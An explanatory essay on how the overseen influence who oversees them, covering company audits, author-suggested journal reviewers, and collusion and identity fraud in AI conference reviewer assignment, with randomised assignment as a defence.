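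The American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper* describes interviews with 21 experienced Big Four partners that suggest how managers keep their influence. The partners considered today's audit committees more diligent, independent and technically able than earlier ones, but thought the chief executive or chief financial officer often had the most "actual influence" over hiring and firing the auditor. Auditors and managers also usually settled contentious accounting questions before these reached the committee. A committee that hears only about settled disputes has little chance to protect an auditor under pressure. Interviews with 21 partners can't show how common this is, but their own contracts are at stake, and their belief that managers control those contracts could affect their work even if it were mistaken.

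*Auditor Hiring Control* (2023) reports separate experiments with experienced auditors and with people who prepare accounts. Both groups saw management as more powerful when it controlled hiring. Surprisingly, auditors who saw management as more powerful were more willing to challenge it, perhaps because noticing a threat to their independence made them more sceptical. But the experiment varied who controlled hiring rather than perceived power itself, so other factors may have influenced both auditors' perceptions and their willingness to challenge management. The auditors also did not risk losing a real client.

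In these studies, the evidence that managers kept much of their influence after 2002 is stronger than the evidence for any estimate of the harm. The act changed who signs the contract, but auditors still work with managers all year and see the committee only at intervals, which the act couldn't easily change.

### Disclosure and compulsory rotation

Compulsory disclosure leaves the choice of auditor with the company but discourages switching. A listed US company must promptly report a change of auditor, along with any disagreements with the old auditor and any unfavourable opinions in the previous two years. Under professional rules that Lennox described in 2002, the outgoing auditor also notified the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, so a company couldn't easily hide the change. Share prices tended to fall when a company reported a disagreement, so managers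 who own shares have a reason to avoid one.

Lennox found that US companies shopped for favorable audit opinions despite these disclosure rules. Companies gave a reason for only 163 of the 828 auditor dismissals, most often that they wanted lower fees. Disclosure also works only when an auditor leaves. If the auditor gives way to keep the contract, the company has no disagreement or change of auditor to report.

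Compulsory rotation limits how long an auditor can keep a client. Since 2016, European Union law has required listed companies, banks and insurers to change audit firms after at most ten years. Member states may extend this to 20 years if the company puts the contract out to tender, or to 24 if two firms audit it jointly. The audit committee must normally run a tender and offer the board at least two candidates. EU law also forbids companies from dismissing an auditor over a disagreement about accounting.

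The ten-year maximum removes an auditor's fear of losing renewal only in its last permitted year, because the company can decline to renew it before then. The company also chooses each successor under rotation, which is why Gujarat's three-year limit did little to prevent false reports. A fixed term that neither side could shorten would protect the auditor better than a maximum does, but the company would still choose the auditor at the start.

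The US requires an audit's lead partners to step down after five years, but their firm may stay indefinitely. In 2011 the PCAOB raised the idea of requiring companies to change firms too. Companies and audit firms objected that this would raise costs and that new auditors miss more problems because they know the client less well. In 2013 the House of Representatives voted 321 to 62 to forbid the PCAOB from requiring firm rotation. The Senate never passed the bill, but the PCAOB dropped the idea the following year. The misstatements that Choi and colleagues found after shoppers switched lend some support to the objection about new auditors. However, those companies chose when to leave and whom to hire, so the finding may be a poor guide to what would happen if the law required every company to switch.

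### The proposal to assign credit raters

Congress came closer to taking the choice away entirely from bond issuers, who choose and pay the credit rating agencies that rate their bonds. After the financial crisis of 2008, in which many highly rated mortgage securities defaulted, Senators Al Franken and Roger Wicker proposed a board, with investors in the majority, that would choose which agency gave each new structured security (a bond backed by a pool of loans) its first rating. The board could have chosen agencies by lottery or by a formula that included their past accuracy, but it couldn't have considered the issuer's preference. The Senate adopted the proposal in May 2010 by 64 to 35.

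Issuers could still have bought further ratings from agencies of their choice, but they could not have suppressed the assigned rating, so investors could have compared them. This would have weakened ratings shopping without banning it. The proposal's main risk was that agencies would have less reason to work carefully if they received assignments regardless of the quality of their work, so the link to past accuracy mattered.

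The final Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 dropped the board and instead required the SEC to study the matter, then set up an assignment system if it judged one necessary or appropriate. SEC staff published their study in December 2012, and the SEC held a public discussion in 2013 but never adopted a system. Issuers therefore kept the choice, and the US has no results from central assignment to compare with those from Gujarat's lottery.

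### US audit regulation in 2026

The PCAOB's inspections matter more when the audit committee has less control over hiring, because they can catch a lenient auditor no matter who hired it. The SEC, not the audit firms, chooses the PCAOB's board and sets its budget, and most of the money comes from a compulsory fee on listed companies and brokers. In this respect, the PCAOB is better protected from the firms it inspects than those firms are from their clients.

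By February 2026, the SEC had replaced four of the five members of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), according to Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* (2026). Ho's *SEC Names New PCAOB Chairman and Board Members, Marking Leadership Shift* (2026) reports that the new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired partner of EY, one of the firms the board inspects. His appointment would be a case of selection influence only if audit firms had helped bring it about. The SEC also cut the board's 2026 budget by 9.4% to $362.1 million. In *Statement On PCAOB 2026 Budget* (2026), SEC chairman Atkins called this the start of "refocusing the PCAOB on its core mission". The chair's pay fell by 52% and the other members' by 42%, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget with Major Cuts to Spending* (2026).

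A planned change to inspections would give audit firms some control over what inspectors examine. Logothetis wants inspectors to use each firm's internal assessments to identify the clients and accounting areas that need most scrutiny, as Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026) reports. This could make inspections more productive, because firms know best where their audits are weak. But a firm that expects flagged audits to be inspected has a reason to flag fewer. Inspecting some audits at random would limit this, much as random backchecks did in Gujarat.

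In August the PCAOB planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate within weeks (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). Senator Elizabeth Warren had already urged it to strengthen its standards, inspections and enforcement (Gibson Dunn, 2026, *Accounting Firm Quarterly Update Q2 2026*). In November the SEC approved amendments to a standard that governs how audit firms control the quality of their own work and takes effect on 15 December 2026 (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*). None of these changes affects who hires a company's auditor.

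## Journal authors who suggest their own reviewers

At scholarly journals, reviewers are chosen by an editor who doesn't work for the author. The editor typically asks two or three researchers in the field to review a manuscript and recommend whether to publish it, and then decides. Many journals also invite authors to suggest reviewers and to name people they want excluded, but the editor can ignore both lists. Authors don't pay the reviewers or decide whether they get more work, so a lenient reviewer has less to gain than a lenient auditor. Peer review is therefore a fairly good way to test the effect of nomination alone.

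Some journals require authors to suggest reviewers. According to *Are reviewers suggested by authors as good as those chosen by editors?* (Wager, Parkin and Tamber, 2006), BioMed Central, a publisher of medical journals, required four names from each author and asked authors to leave out colleagues and recent co-authors. Authors didn't always comply, and editors relied on reviewers to disclose conflicts of interest.

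Editors ask authors to suggest reviewers partly because authors know their own field. Bornmann and Daniel (2010), in *Do Author-Suggested Reviewers Rate Submissions More Favorably than Editor-Suggested Reviewers?*, quote an editor at the BMJ, a general medical journal, who argued that the best reviewers may be unknown to anyone outside the subject. Reviewers have also become harder to recruit. At journals using the ScholarOne submission system, reviewers accepted 43% of invitations in 2018 but only 22% in 2024, according to NISO's *New Report Highlights Trends and Challenges in Peer Review* (2026). Editors now send an average of 4.5 invitations per review, nearly twice as many as in 2018, according to Silverchair's *Everyone in scholarly publishing has heard the warning*. PLOS, a publisher of open-access journals, tells its editors to allow about an hour to find eight candidates.

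### Acceptance rates

The newest large study, AIP Publishing's *Integrity in Peer Review*, covers more than 35,000 manuscripts submitted to the publisher's 37 journals between January 2024 and June 2025. The journals accepted 89% of manuscripts that only author-suggested reviewers had read and 61% of those that no suggested reviewer had read.

Acuna, Teplitskiy and colleagues found a similar pattern in 7,965 neuroscience manuscripts at PLOS ONE from 2011 and 2012, when the journal required authors to suggest reviewers (*Author-suggested reviewers rate manuscripts much more favorably*, 2022).

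| Who reviewed the manuscript | Accepted, AIP Publishing | Accepted, PLOS ONE neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
| Only author-suggested reviewers | 89% | 89% |
| A mix | 78% | 79% |
| No author-suggested reviewers | 61% | 67% |

PLOS ONE asks reviewers only whether a paper is technically sound, and publishes whatever passes. Reviewers' taste therefore matters less than at a journal that also judges novelty or importance, so Acuna and colleagues expected the gap to be larger elsewhere. AIP Publishing's gap is a little larger, at 28 percentage points compared with PLOS ONE's 22, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to confirm the prediction.

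AIP Publishing found no relationship between how often a journal used suggested reviewers and how many papers it accepted. If suggested reviewers simply added acceptances, journals that used them more should accept more papers. Perhaps each journal accepts roughly the share of papers it wants, in which case an author who gets lenient reviewers takes a place that would have gone to another author. Or perhaps much of the gap comes from which papers get suggested reviewers.

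### Two reviewers of the same manuscript

Editors don't assign suggested reviewers at random. An editor might accept the author's candidates for a promising paper and look harder for critics of a doubtful one. Once the first reports arrive, the editor may stop there if two suggested reviewers both like the paper, but call in someone else if they disagree, which moves the paper into the mixed group. Either habit would raise the acceptance rate of papers with only suggested reviewers, even if those reviewers were no more lenient than anyone else.

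Comparing suggested and editor-chosen reviewers of the same manuscript avoids this problem. In such a comparison, AIP Publishing found that suggested reviewers recommended rejection 12% of the time and editor-chosen reviewers 18% of the time. Acuna and colleagues treated the four possible recommendations, from rejection to acceptance, as equally spaced steps. Suggested reviewers were more favourable by 0.36 of a step across all manuscripts, but by only 0.22 of a step in the 2,488 manuscripts that had both kinds of reviewer, though even this gap is far too large to be chance.

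To estimate roughly how much of the difference in acceptance rates this leniency could explain, suppose a paper has two reviewers who judge independently, and the editor accepts it if neither recommends rejection. At AIP Publishing's rates, editors would accept 77% of papers with two author-suggested reviewers and 67% with two reviewers they chose themselves. That gap is ten points, while AIP Publishing observed 28. Real editors also weigh requests for revision and the content of the reports, so the estimate isn't precise, but it suggests that a good part of the 28 points reflects differences between the papers.

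Bornmann and Daniel studied *Atmospheric Chemistry and Physics*, a journal that publishes reviewers' comments online, which supporters of public review hoped would make reviewers more objective. Of 135 manuscripts that had both a reviewer the author suggested and one the author had not suggested, the suggested reviewer made the more favourable recommendation on 22% and the less favourable one on 11%, and the two agreed on the rest. In a set of 552 manuscripts, the odds of a worse rating were 30% to 42% lower when the author had suggested the reviewer, even after Bornmann and Daniel adjusted for how often other researchers later cited the work, a crude measure of its quality.

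None of these comparisons shows why suggested reviewers are kinder. They may know the subject better and see merit that an outsider misses. They may also be easier to please in general. Acuna and colleagues didn't adjust for how strict each reviewer was on other papers, so their comparison can't rule this out. Seniority is a less likely explanation. Suggested reviewers at PLOS ONE tended to have stronger publication records, but reviewers with stronger records gave, if anything, slightly harsher scores.

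Bornmann and Daniel point out that only an experiment that randomly assigned manuscripts to the two kinds of reviewer could prove bias. They doubt a journal could properly run one, because it would interfere with decisions on real papers.

### Similar reviews, kinder verdicts

Wager and colleagues studied 100 submissions to BioMed Central's medical journals, each with one reviewer suggested by its authors and one chosen by the editor. Two raters scored the reports without knowing which was which, using a standard questionnaire on matters such as whether the reviewer discussed the study's methods and backed up criticisms with examples. The average scores were almost the same, at 2.24 out of 5 for suggested reviewers and 2.34 for the others. But only 10 of the suggested reviewers initially recommended rejection, compared with 23 of the editors' choices.

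The verdicts converged after authors answered the criticisms, and 10 suggested reviewers and 14 others then recommended rejection. The first verdict can still matter a great deal, because an editor may reject a paper before its author can persuade a critic.

*Differences in review quality and recommendations for publication* (Schroter, Tite and colleagues, 2006) came closer to an experiment. Editors at ten biomedical journals chose reviewers for 329 manuscripts as usual. Administrators then used a fixed procedure to request extra reviews from each author's list, so editors couldn't reserve these reviewers for papers they already liked. Again, the reviews were about equal in quality but the recommendations differed, with 13% of suggested reviewers recommending rejection, compared with 24% of the others. When the two kinds of reviewer disagreed, the final decision matched the suggested reviewer's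 preference 50.9% of the time, which suggests that editors weren't discounting the more favorable reports.

*Retrospective analysis of the quality of reports* (Kowalczuk, Dudbridge and colleagues, 2015) examined 800 reports at three journals and also found that suggested reviewers wrote reports of the same quality as other reviewers but made more favorable recommendations. At two of these journals, the other reviewers' recommendations predicted the final decision better than those of suggested reviewers. Editors may have placed more trust in the reviewers they chose themselves. But a recommendation to reject may also carry more weight than a favorable one, whoever makes it, and only 2% to 5% of suggested reviewers at these two journals recommended rejection.

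Equal quality scores are less reassuring than they seem because, as Kowalczuk and colleagues note, the questionnaire measures how thorough a report is. A thorough report can still miss a flaw that should get the paper rejected.

Authors choosing among honest reviewers would produce this combination of careful reports and kind verdicts. Researchers often disagree about whether a method is sound or a result is interesting, and an author who has heard them at conferences can guess who will be sympathetic. Those reviewers can write what they think. They needn't know that the author suggested them, and in Wager and colleagues' study the journal had not told the reviewers. The author gains in much the same way as a plant that submits the lowest of several honest readings, except that the author has to predict the verdicts.

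Courtesy may add to the effect, because a reviewer who knows the author may find it awkward to sign a rejection. Schroter and colleagues found a larger gap in recommendations to accept at the BMJ, where reviewers signed their reports, than at journals with anonymous review. But Kowalczuk and colleagues found that suggested reviewers were kinder under both signed and anonymous review.

The rival explanation is that suggested reviewers are better informed, like the more expert office that some companies moved to within the same audit firm. Research funders have faced the same question. *Gender and other potential biases in peer review* (Severin, Martins and colleagues, 2020) analysed 38,250 reports on applications to the Swiss National Science Foundation. Reviewers nominated by applicants scored proposals 0.49 points higher on a six-point scale than other reviewers did, after adjustment for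 the field and for traits of the applicant and reviewer. The data couldn't show whether favouritism or expertise caused the higher scores, but the foundation thought favouritism more likely and stopped taking nominations in 2016.

*Homophily in grant evaluations* (Fuchs-Schündeln and Holub, 2026), a study of 37,073 applications to the European Research Council, gives some support for that judgement. Reviewers gave higher scores to applicants who shared their citizenship or country of work, and further tests made it unlikely that better information explained the difference. Sharing a citizenship or country is different from being nominated by the applicant, so the study shows only that closeness to an applicant can raise scores without adding knowledge.

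### Mixed panels

AIP Publishing recommends that editors combine author-suggested reviewers with others they find independently. The editor then gets the suggested reviewer's specialist knowledge and a report from someone the author did not choose. Bornmann and Daniel recommend using more than one editor-chosen reviewer, so that the editor can weigh the suggested reviewer's report against the others.

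The effect of a suggested reviewer depends on whether they replace one of the editor's choices or join the panel as an extra. In the calculation above, two reviewers chosen by the editor let through 67% of papers. Replacing one of them with a suggested reviewer raises this to 72%, which is half the gain from replacing both. If the suggested reviewer joins as a third and all three must be satisfied, the author gains nothing, because the editor's two choices can still block the paper. If the editor follows the majority instead, the author's candidate can settle a split between the other two. Adding a reviewer also requires another 4.5 invitations on average, and the shortage of reviewers was one reason to ask authors for names.

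Wager and colleagues add that journals should use the same proportion of suggested reviewers for every paper. Otherwise two equally good papers face different odds because one editor was short of time. Even a fixed proportion doesn't treat authors fully equally, because some know more people and can better predict what they will think. The publisher F1000 used to have authors name their reviewers, but found that early-career researchers and others with few contacts could struggle to do so. Its own staff now find the reviewers.

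### Journals that stopped asking

PLOS ONE ended author suggestions in 2014. The *Journal of Neurochemistry* did the same in 2018, after finding that it accepted 52% of papers with at least one suggested reviewer and 32% of papers with none. Its editor, Jörg Schulz, explained the decision in Retraction Watch's *Why one journal will no longer accept author-suggested reviewers* (2018). The journal had seen little sign of authors inventing reviewers' identities, which had led other journals to act. But its editors had rated reviews from suggested reviewers and other reviewers as equally good, so suggestions seemed to make a large difference to outcomes without improving the reviews.

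The 20-point gap has the same weakness as the other comparisons between different papers, and alone it doesn't show that suggestions cause bad decisions. The case for ending suggestions rests more on how little they seem to help. Editors at the *Journal of Neurochemistry* took two or three days to select and invite reviewers whether or not they used the author's suggestions, because they had to check every candidate. At PLOS ONE, suggested reviewers accepted 46% of invitations, while those chosen by editors accepted 59%. But AIP Publishing describes suggested reviewers as highly responsive, so whether suggestions save editors time may depend on the field.

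Author suggestions are hardest to end in narrow specialties, where an editor may not know whom to ask. Software can help by matching a manuscript to researchers who have published on the same topic. Acuna and colleagues mention a 2015 neuroscience conference where reviewers picked automatically were as competent in the topic as those picked by hand, and more confident in their scores. According to Silverchair's *Prophy Brings Explainable Reviewer Matching to ScholarOne Manuscripts* (2026), a matching tool that shows editors the reasons for each recommendation became available in ScholarOne in October 2026.

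### Reviewers whom authors oppose

Several of these reforms still let authors oppose reviewers. The Swiss foundation kept its exclusion list, and the *Journal of Neurochemistry* still avoids opposed reviewers where it can. *Disabling the suggest reviewers feature in Editorial Manager* (Journal of Bioscience and Bioengineering, 2024) announced an end to suggestions but not to exclusions.

Editors nearly always grant authors' requests to exclude a reviewer. Authors opposed at least one reviewer for 1,902 (24%) of the PLOS ONE manuscripts, and editors invited an opposed reviewer for only 78 of those. When opposed reviewers read the same manuscripts as reviewers chosen by editors, the opposed reviewers were harsher by 0.80 of a step, more than three times the leniency of suggested reviewers. That figure comes from only 42 manuscripts, which were unusual. Schulz said that his journal used opposed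 reviewers only in exceptional cases, such as when too few others would agree or the paper needed a particular expert.

Authors evidently know who will be hard on them, but the scores can't show whether those reviewers are hostile rivals or the people best placed to find the paper's faults. Protecting authors from rivals is a good reason to keep an exclusion list. Exclusions matter more in small fields. If hundreds of people could review a paper, the editor would probably never have picked the two the author opposes. But when there are only five possible reviewers, opposing two may remove every likely critic, even if the author suggests no one.

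## Rigged reviewer assignment at computer science conferences

A journal editor picks reviewers one paper at a time and can ignore the names an author suggests. Large computer science conferences receive thousands of papers at a single deadline and must find reviewers within days, so they leave most of the choice to software. Submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). NeurIPS recruited 20,518 reviewers in 2025 and accepted about a quarter of the papers.

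Many of these reviewers are also authors. ICML, another large machine-learning conference, requires authors to nominate a qualified person to review for the conference with every paper they submit, according to Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*. Authors and reviewers therefore often know each other. Reviewers also have a say in which papers they get, so an author with a willing friend among them can influence who judges the paper.

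### Bids and match scores

Reviewers look through titles and abstracts and bid on papers, typically on a scale from "eager" to "not willing". Software separately compares each paper's text with each reviewer's past publications. The conference combines the two into a match score for every pair of reviewer and paper. An optimiser then finds the assignment with the highest total score that keeps reviewers within their workload limits and avoids declared conflicts of interest.

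A reviewer's bid on a paper can outweigh their expertise. The AAAI conference on artificial intelligence starts with a text score between 0 and 1 and raises it to a power that depends on the bid (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Robustness in Paper–Reviewer Assignment for AAAI 2026*). The power is 0.25 for "eager", 1 for no bid and 20 for "not willing". A reviewer with a text score of 0.3 who bids "eager" ends up with 0.74, ahead of a better-qualified reviewer who scores 0.7 and doesn't bid.

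At AAAI 2021, 77.4% of assignments went to reviewers who had bid positively on the paper. *Tradeoffs in Preventing Manipulation in Paper Bidding for Reviewer Assignment* (Jecmen, Shah and colleagues, 2022) reports the organisers' rough estimate that four fifths of those matches might not have happened without the bid. Conferences keep bidding because it corrects the text-matching software's mistakes and reviewers feel more confident about papers they asked for.

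### Collusion and false identities

In a collusion ring, authors and reviewers secretly agree to bid to review each other's papers and recommend acceptance. *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments* (Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) quotes an account that investigators found such a ring at a conference of the ACM, a computing society. Reviewers can also bid on a rival's paper to get it rejected, which is called torpedo reviewing. In that case the overseer chooses whom to oversee, rather than the overseen choosing the overseer, but both kinds of cheating depend on a particular reviewer being assigned to a particular paper.

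Some dishonest researchers have posed as other researchers and then tried to review papers they had submitted under their real names, as Shah, Bok and colleagues (2025) describe in *Identity Theft in AI Conference Peer Review*. Some created several false profiles. OpenReview, a non-profit platform that handles reviewing for most leading AI conferences, found 94 reviewer profiles with false identities in investigations from February to April 2024 and in April 2025. An impostor who succeeds takes a place on the panel meant for an independent reviewer.

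OpenReview had confirmed the email address on all 94 profiles, but this showed only that somebody controlled each address. Ninety-four is a small number beside the platform's tens of thousands of reviewers, but it counts only the profiles that staff caught, so it is weak evidence of how common the fraud is.

Shah and colleagues consider it infeasible to check official identity documents for so many people in the few days available. They recommend tying each reviewer to the account that submitted that person's earlier papers, having established researchers vouch for newcomers, and looking closely at profiles created just before a deadline.

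### A lottery with a probability cap

The standard optimiser always produces the same assignment from the same scores, so a cheater who can raise one score far enough is certain to get the paper. In their 2020 paper, Jecmen and colleagues made the assignment a lottery that limits any reviewer's chance of getting any given paper. The lottery gives better matches a higher probability because most reviewers can't judge most papers. The lottery that assigned pollution auditors in Gujarat didn't need to do this, because it could treat audit firms as interchangeable.

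The first step is to choose the probabilities. Let S(r,p) be the match score of reviewer r for paper p, and F(r,p) the probability that r gets p. The algorithm maximises the expected total match, which is the sum of S(r,p) × F(r,p) over all pairs, under three limits:

- Each reviewer's probabilities add up to no more than the number of papers a reviewer may take.
- Each paper's probabilities add up to exactly the number of reviewers it needs.
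- Every probability lies between 0 and the cap, Q.

This is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly even with millions of unknowns. Setting Q to 1 gives the ordinary assignment. The organisers can also set a lower cap for particular pairs, such as a reviewer and author who have worked together.

The second step draws an actual assignment with those probabilities. Drawing each pair separately won't do, because one paper might get no reviewers and another six. The algorithm instead looks for a loop of undecided pairs, such as reviewer A with paper 1, paper 1 with reviewer B, B with paper 2, and paper 2 with A. It raises and lowers alternate probabilities around the loop by the same amount until at least one reaches 0 or 1, then repeats with another loop until it has settled every pair. (Where reviewers have spare capacity, a loop can run through that capacity too.)

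Each loop allows two moves, one in each direction. Suppose A has a 0.9 chance of paper 1 and a 0.1 chance of paper 2, and B has the reverse. The algorithm can raise the two 0.9s by 0.1, which gives A paper 1, or lower them by 0.9, which gives A paper 2. It makes the first move with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1. In general, for moves of sizes α and β, the probabilities are β/(α+β) and α/(α+β). This makes the average change zero, so every pair keeps the probability it started with.

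The guarantee holds however reviewers bid, because bids affect only the scores. The cap limits the probabilities separately, and the linear program must respect it even if a dishonest bid makes one score enormous. The draw then preserves those probabilities. The guarantee doesn't depend on how a cheater raises a score, so it also covers false claims of expertise and doctored publication lists.

Jecmen and colleagues tested this on data from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), adding simulated bids and one dishonest reviewer. Under the standard method, the reviewer with the eighth-best text score for a paper never got it without bidding, but always could by bidding strategically. Even the hundredth-best succeeded more than a quarter of the time. A lottery with a cap of 0.5 limited every reviewer's chance of getting a given paper to one half. It slightly helped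 some dishonest reviewers with very poor text scores, because more reviewers had a chance at each paper, but their chances stayed low. Nobody can run the same test at a real conference without knowing which bids were dishonest.

### The cost in match quality

A cap moves some probability from the best reviewers to the next best, so its cost depends on how good the next best are. Take two papers that need one reviewer each, and two reviewers who can each take one paper, with these match scores:

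| | Paper 1 | Paper 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Reviewer B | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The best assignment gives paper 1 to A and paper 2 to B, for a total of 1.7. A cap of 0.5 forces every probability to be exactly 0.5. The draw then produces the best assignment half the time and the swap, which totals only 0.5, the other half. The expected total falls to 1.1, or 65% of the best.

Adding reviewer C, who scores 0.8 on paper 1, and reviewer D, who scores 0.7 on paper 2, leaves the best total at 1.7, but the cap now splits paper 1 between A and C and paper 2 between B and D. The expected total is 1.6, or 94% of the best.

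ICLR 2018 had 2,435 reviewers for 911 papers. Jecmen and colleagues found that capping the probability of assigning any reviewer to any paper at 0.5 kept 90.8% of the best total match score. They assumed that each paper needed three reviewers and that each reviewer could take six papers, so the conference had over five times the reviewing capacity it needed. Under a cap of 0.5, each paper must spread its three places over at least six reviewers. If workload limits rarely affected assignments, the fourth to sixth choices would have scored roughly 82% as high as the first three. Small conferences have less room to lower the cap. In one dataset with only 24 reviewers, a cap of 0.1 was impossible because each paper's probabilities could add up to at most 2.4, short of the three reviewers it needed.

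The match score is only a prediction of how good a review will be, and the ICLR scores were based on text, without bids. A 9% drop in match score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that reviews are 9% worse.

A conference could also limit dishonest bidding by showing each reviewer a random half of the papers and assigning only papers that the reviewer had seen. This too limits a cheater's chance of getting a particular paper to 50%. In their 2022 comparison, Jecmen and colleagues proved that, given the same bids, a cap of 0.5 always does at least as well as this method on expected match. This is because the random display produces a set of assignment probabilities, none above 0.5, and the linear program finds the best such set.

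Another method predicts each reviewer's bids from text scores and subject areas, then assigns papers using the predictions. It resists dishonest bids well, but it also reduces the influence of honest ones. In a test on 1,000 reviewers, more than half would have received the same papers if they hadn't bid at all.

### Rings and repeated attempts

The cap limits each reviewer separately, so it helps less against a group. Suppose a paper needs three reviewers and the cap is 0.5. If six colluders have the six highest scores for it, the optimiser may assign each of them with probability 0.5, and all three places then go to colluders. One person with several false profiles could gain in the same way, because the cap applies to each profile. The guarantee therefore depends on OpenReview's ability to keep impostors out.

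Jecmen and colleagues considered limiting the chance that any two given reviewers get the same paper. They proved that finding the best assignment under arbitrary limits of this kind is NP-hard, so no known method can be relied on to solve large cases quickly. The problem becomes manageable if the organisers divide reviewers into separate groups, such as institutions, and allow at most one reviewer from each group on a paper. With random groups of 15 on the ICLR data, this rule didn't reduce the quality of the assignment any further than the cap already had. Grouping by real institution might reduce it more, because colleagues often share a specialty. The rule can't keep colluders from different groups off the same paper.

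Authors can also resubmit a rejected paper to another conference, which gives a colluding reviewer another chance of being assigned it. If that chance is 50% at each conference, the chance of at least one success in three attempts is 87.5%. Honest authors also resubmit, so conferences can't easily treat resubmission as a warning sign. The lottery also doesn't stop an author from approaching a reviewer after the assignment, though that is closer to bribery than to influencing who gets selected.

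### Detecting rings from bids

If organisers could identify colluders, they could keep them from reviewing each other's papers without worsening the match between other reviewers and papers. In *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding*, Jecmen, Shah and colleagues (2024) tested whether bids and authorship records are enough to identify them. They planted artificial rings in two datasets, one with real bids from a 2021 AI conference and one with synthetic bids. They then ran several fraud-detection algorithms designed to detect groups whose members bid unusually often on each other's papers.

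When ten colluders bid on all of one another's papers, the group identified by the best algorithm overlapped with the true ring by 31% on average, measured as the number of people in both groups divided by the number in either. An algorithm that named ten people and got five right would score 33%, so acting on the best algorithm's output alone would mean accusing many innocent reviewers. Honest researchers in a small field also bid on each other's papers, which makes a ring hard to distinguish from a group of specialists.

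Colluders who bid lightly enough to avoid detection by every algorithm could still review up to 30% of one another's papers in one dataset and 24% in the other. The algorithms didn't use text scores or publication histories, and adding these might improve detection.

### Text matching

Conference organisers who distrust bids can rely more on text matching to assign reviewers. The NeurIPS organisers did this in 2025, citing evidence that some reviewers were not acting in good faith. They said the change probably added other kinds of noise to the reviews and meant more work for them to keep decisions consistent, but they considered this an important trade-off.

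Hsieh, Raghunathan and Shah showed in *Vulnerability of Text-Matching in ML/AI Conference Reviewer Assignments to Collusions* that colluders can also raise text scores without manipulating bids. They can do this because reviewers influence which of their past papers the software uses, and authors write the text it compares with those papers. Hsieh and colleagues found that conferences can make this harder by requiring reviewers to keep more papers in their profiles and by averaging a submission's similarity to all of a reviewer's papers instead of using only the closest one. Conferences can combine both changes with a probability cap, which limits the benefit of a high score from any source.

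### Collusion between strangers

Earlier research on collusion rings assumed that the members already trusted each other. Xing and Brian (2026), in *Looking for Bidding Teammates*, describe reviewers who recruit strangers through public social media groups, and model why these strangers keep their deals. A deal that covers only a single round should fail. Once a reviewer has a partner's paper, writing a dishonestly kind review takes effort and risks punishment, while the review of the reviewer's own paper depends on what the partner does. Each therefore does better by reviewing honestly, and if both foresee this, neither makes the deal.

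Partners have more reason to keep a deal when they expect to repeat it. Authors see their own reviews, the next deadline is only months away, and a recruitment group can shun a member who broke a promise. Suppose each partner gains 100 per round from the other's help and loses 30 by helping in return. A partner who cheats gets 100 once and then nothing, while one who keeps the deal nets 70 every round. Keeping the deal is at least as good as cheating if each partner values the next round at 30% or more of the present one.

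AI makes it easier for colluding reviewers to honour their deal by helping them write convincing reviews faster. In Xing and Brian's simulation, 68% of reviewers could sustain collusion when they wrote such reviews by hand, and 92% could with AI help.

Randomised assignment makes the deal less valuable and makes it harder for colluders to tell whether a partner has broken it. Bids are private, so a colluder whose partner doesn't get the paper can't tell whether the partner failed to bid or bid and lost the draw. In the simulation, the strongest bidding strategy got the desired paper 67% of the time without randomisation and 31% with it, while honest reviewers kept 96.8% of their best match. A faithful partner would miss three times in a row only about 4% of the time without randomisation, so three misses would look suspicious, but about 33% of the time with it. Xing and Brian therefore advise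 conferences to publish their caps, so that colluders know a miss is weak evidence that a partner broke the deal.

These numbers come from a simulated conference, and the model's values for what an acceptance is worth and how often conferences catch cheats are assumptions. The argument about private bids depends less on these assumptions, but it requires a cap low enough to make misses common. With a 90% chance of success, a faithful partner would miss three times in a row only once in a thousand.

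### Conferences that use randomised assignment

AAAI used a form of capped random assignment in 2022, together with rules on bidding and geography. It was using the ordinary deterministic method in 2025, then returned to random assignment for 2026. NeurIPS first used random assignment in 2024, according to Xu, Fang and colleagues (2024), and used it again in 2025, according to *A Unified Framework for Scalable and Robust Paper Assignment* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026).

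The NeurIPS organisers deliberately began with moderate randomness. In 2024, the highest probability for any pair was 0.90, and the assignment kept 98% of the best total match. A limit this high barely lowers match quality because it barely constrains the assignment, and a colluder could still succeed up to nine times in ten. On the ICLR data with simulated bids, Cui and colleagues found that a plain cap of 0.9 kept 99.5% of the best total.

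NeurIPS therefore added a second measure, which makes each increase in a reviewer-paper pair's probability count for less than the one before. A pair with probability x contributes x − 0.1x² times its match score, instead of x times the score. When one reviewer already has a 0.9 chance of getting a paper, a little more probability counts only 82% as much as it would for a reviewer with the same score starting from zero. The optimiser then gives some probability to any available reviewer whose score is more than 82% as high. This roughly tripled the number of possible pairs in 2024, from 62,916 to 191,266, but it doesn't lower the guaranteed limit for a cheater who makes one score far higher than the rest.

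AAAI 2026 assigned 22,495 papers to a pool of 24,854 reviewers. Its optimiser penalised assigning past co-authors to review the same paper, and assigning two people to review each other's papers when both had bid to do so. Cui and colleagues report that the first round kept 97.2% of the best possible total match between reviewers and papers, and cut these two-way swaps from 950 under the standard method to none. Many of the 950 were probably innocent, since people in the same field want to read each other's work. Banning swaps may do little by itself. In Xing and Brian's simulation, a ban lowered the success rate of simple colluding pairs only from 31% to 26%, because a reviewer can still favour a partner's paper and have the favour returned at another conference.

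Bids also kept most of their influence over assignments at AAAI 2026. More than half of the reviewers who made at least one positive bid received only papers they had bid on. Cui and colleagues' account of the conference omits the cap's value, so outsiders can't tell how well the cap protected against a determined colluder.

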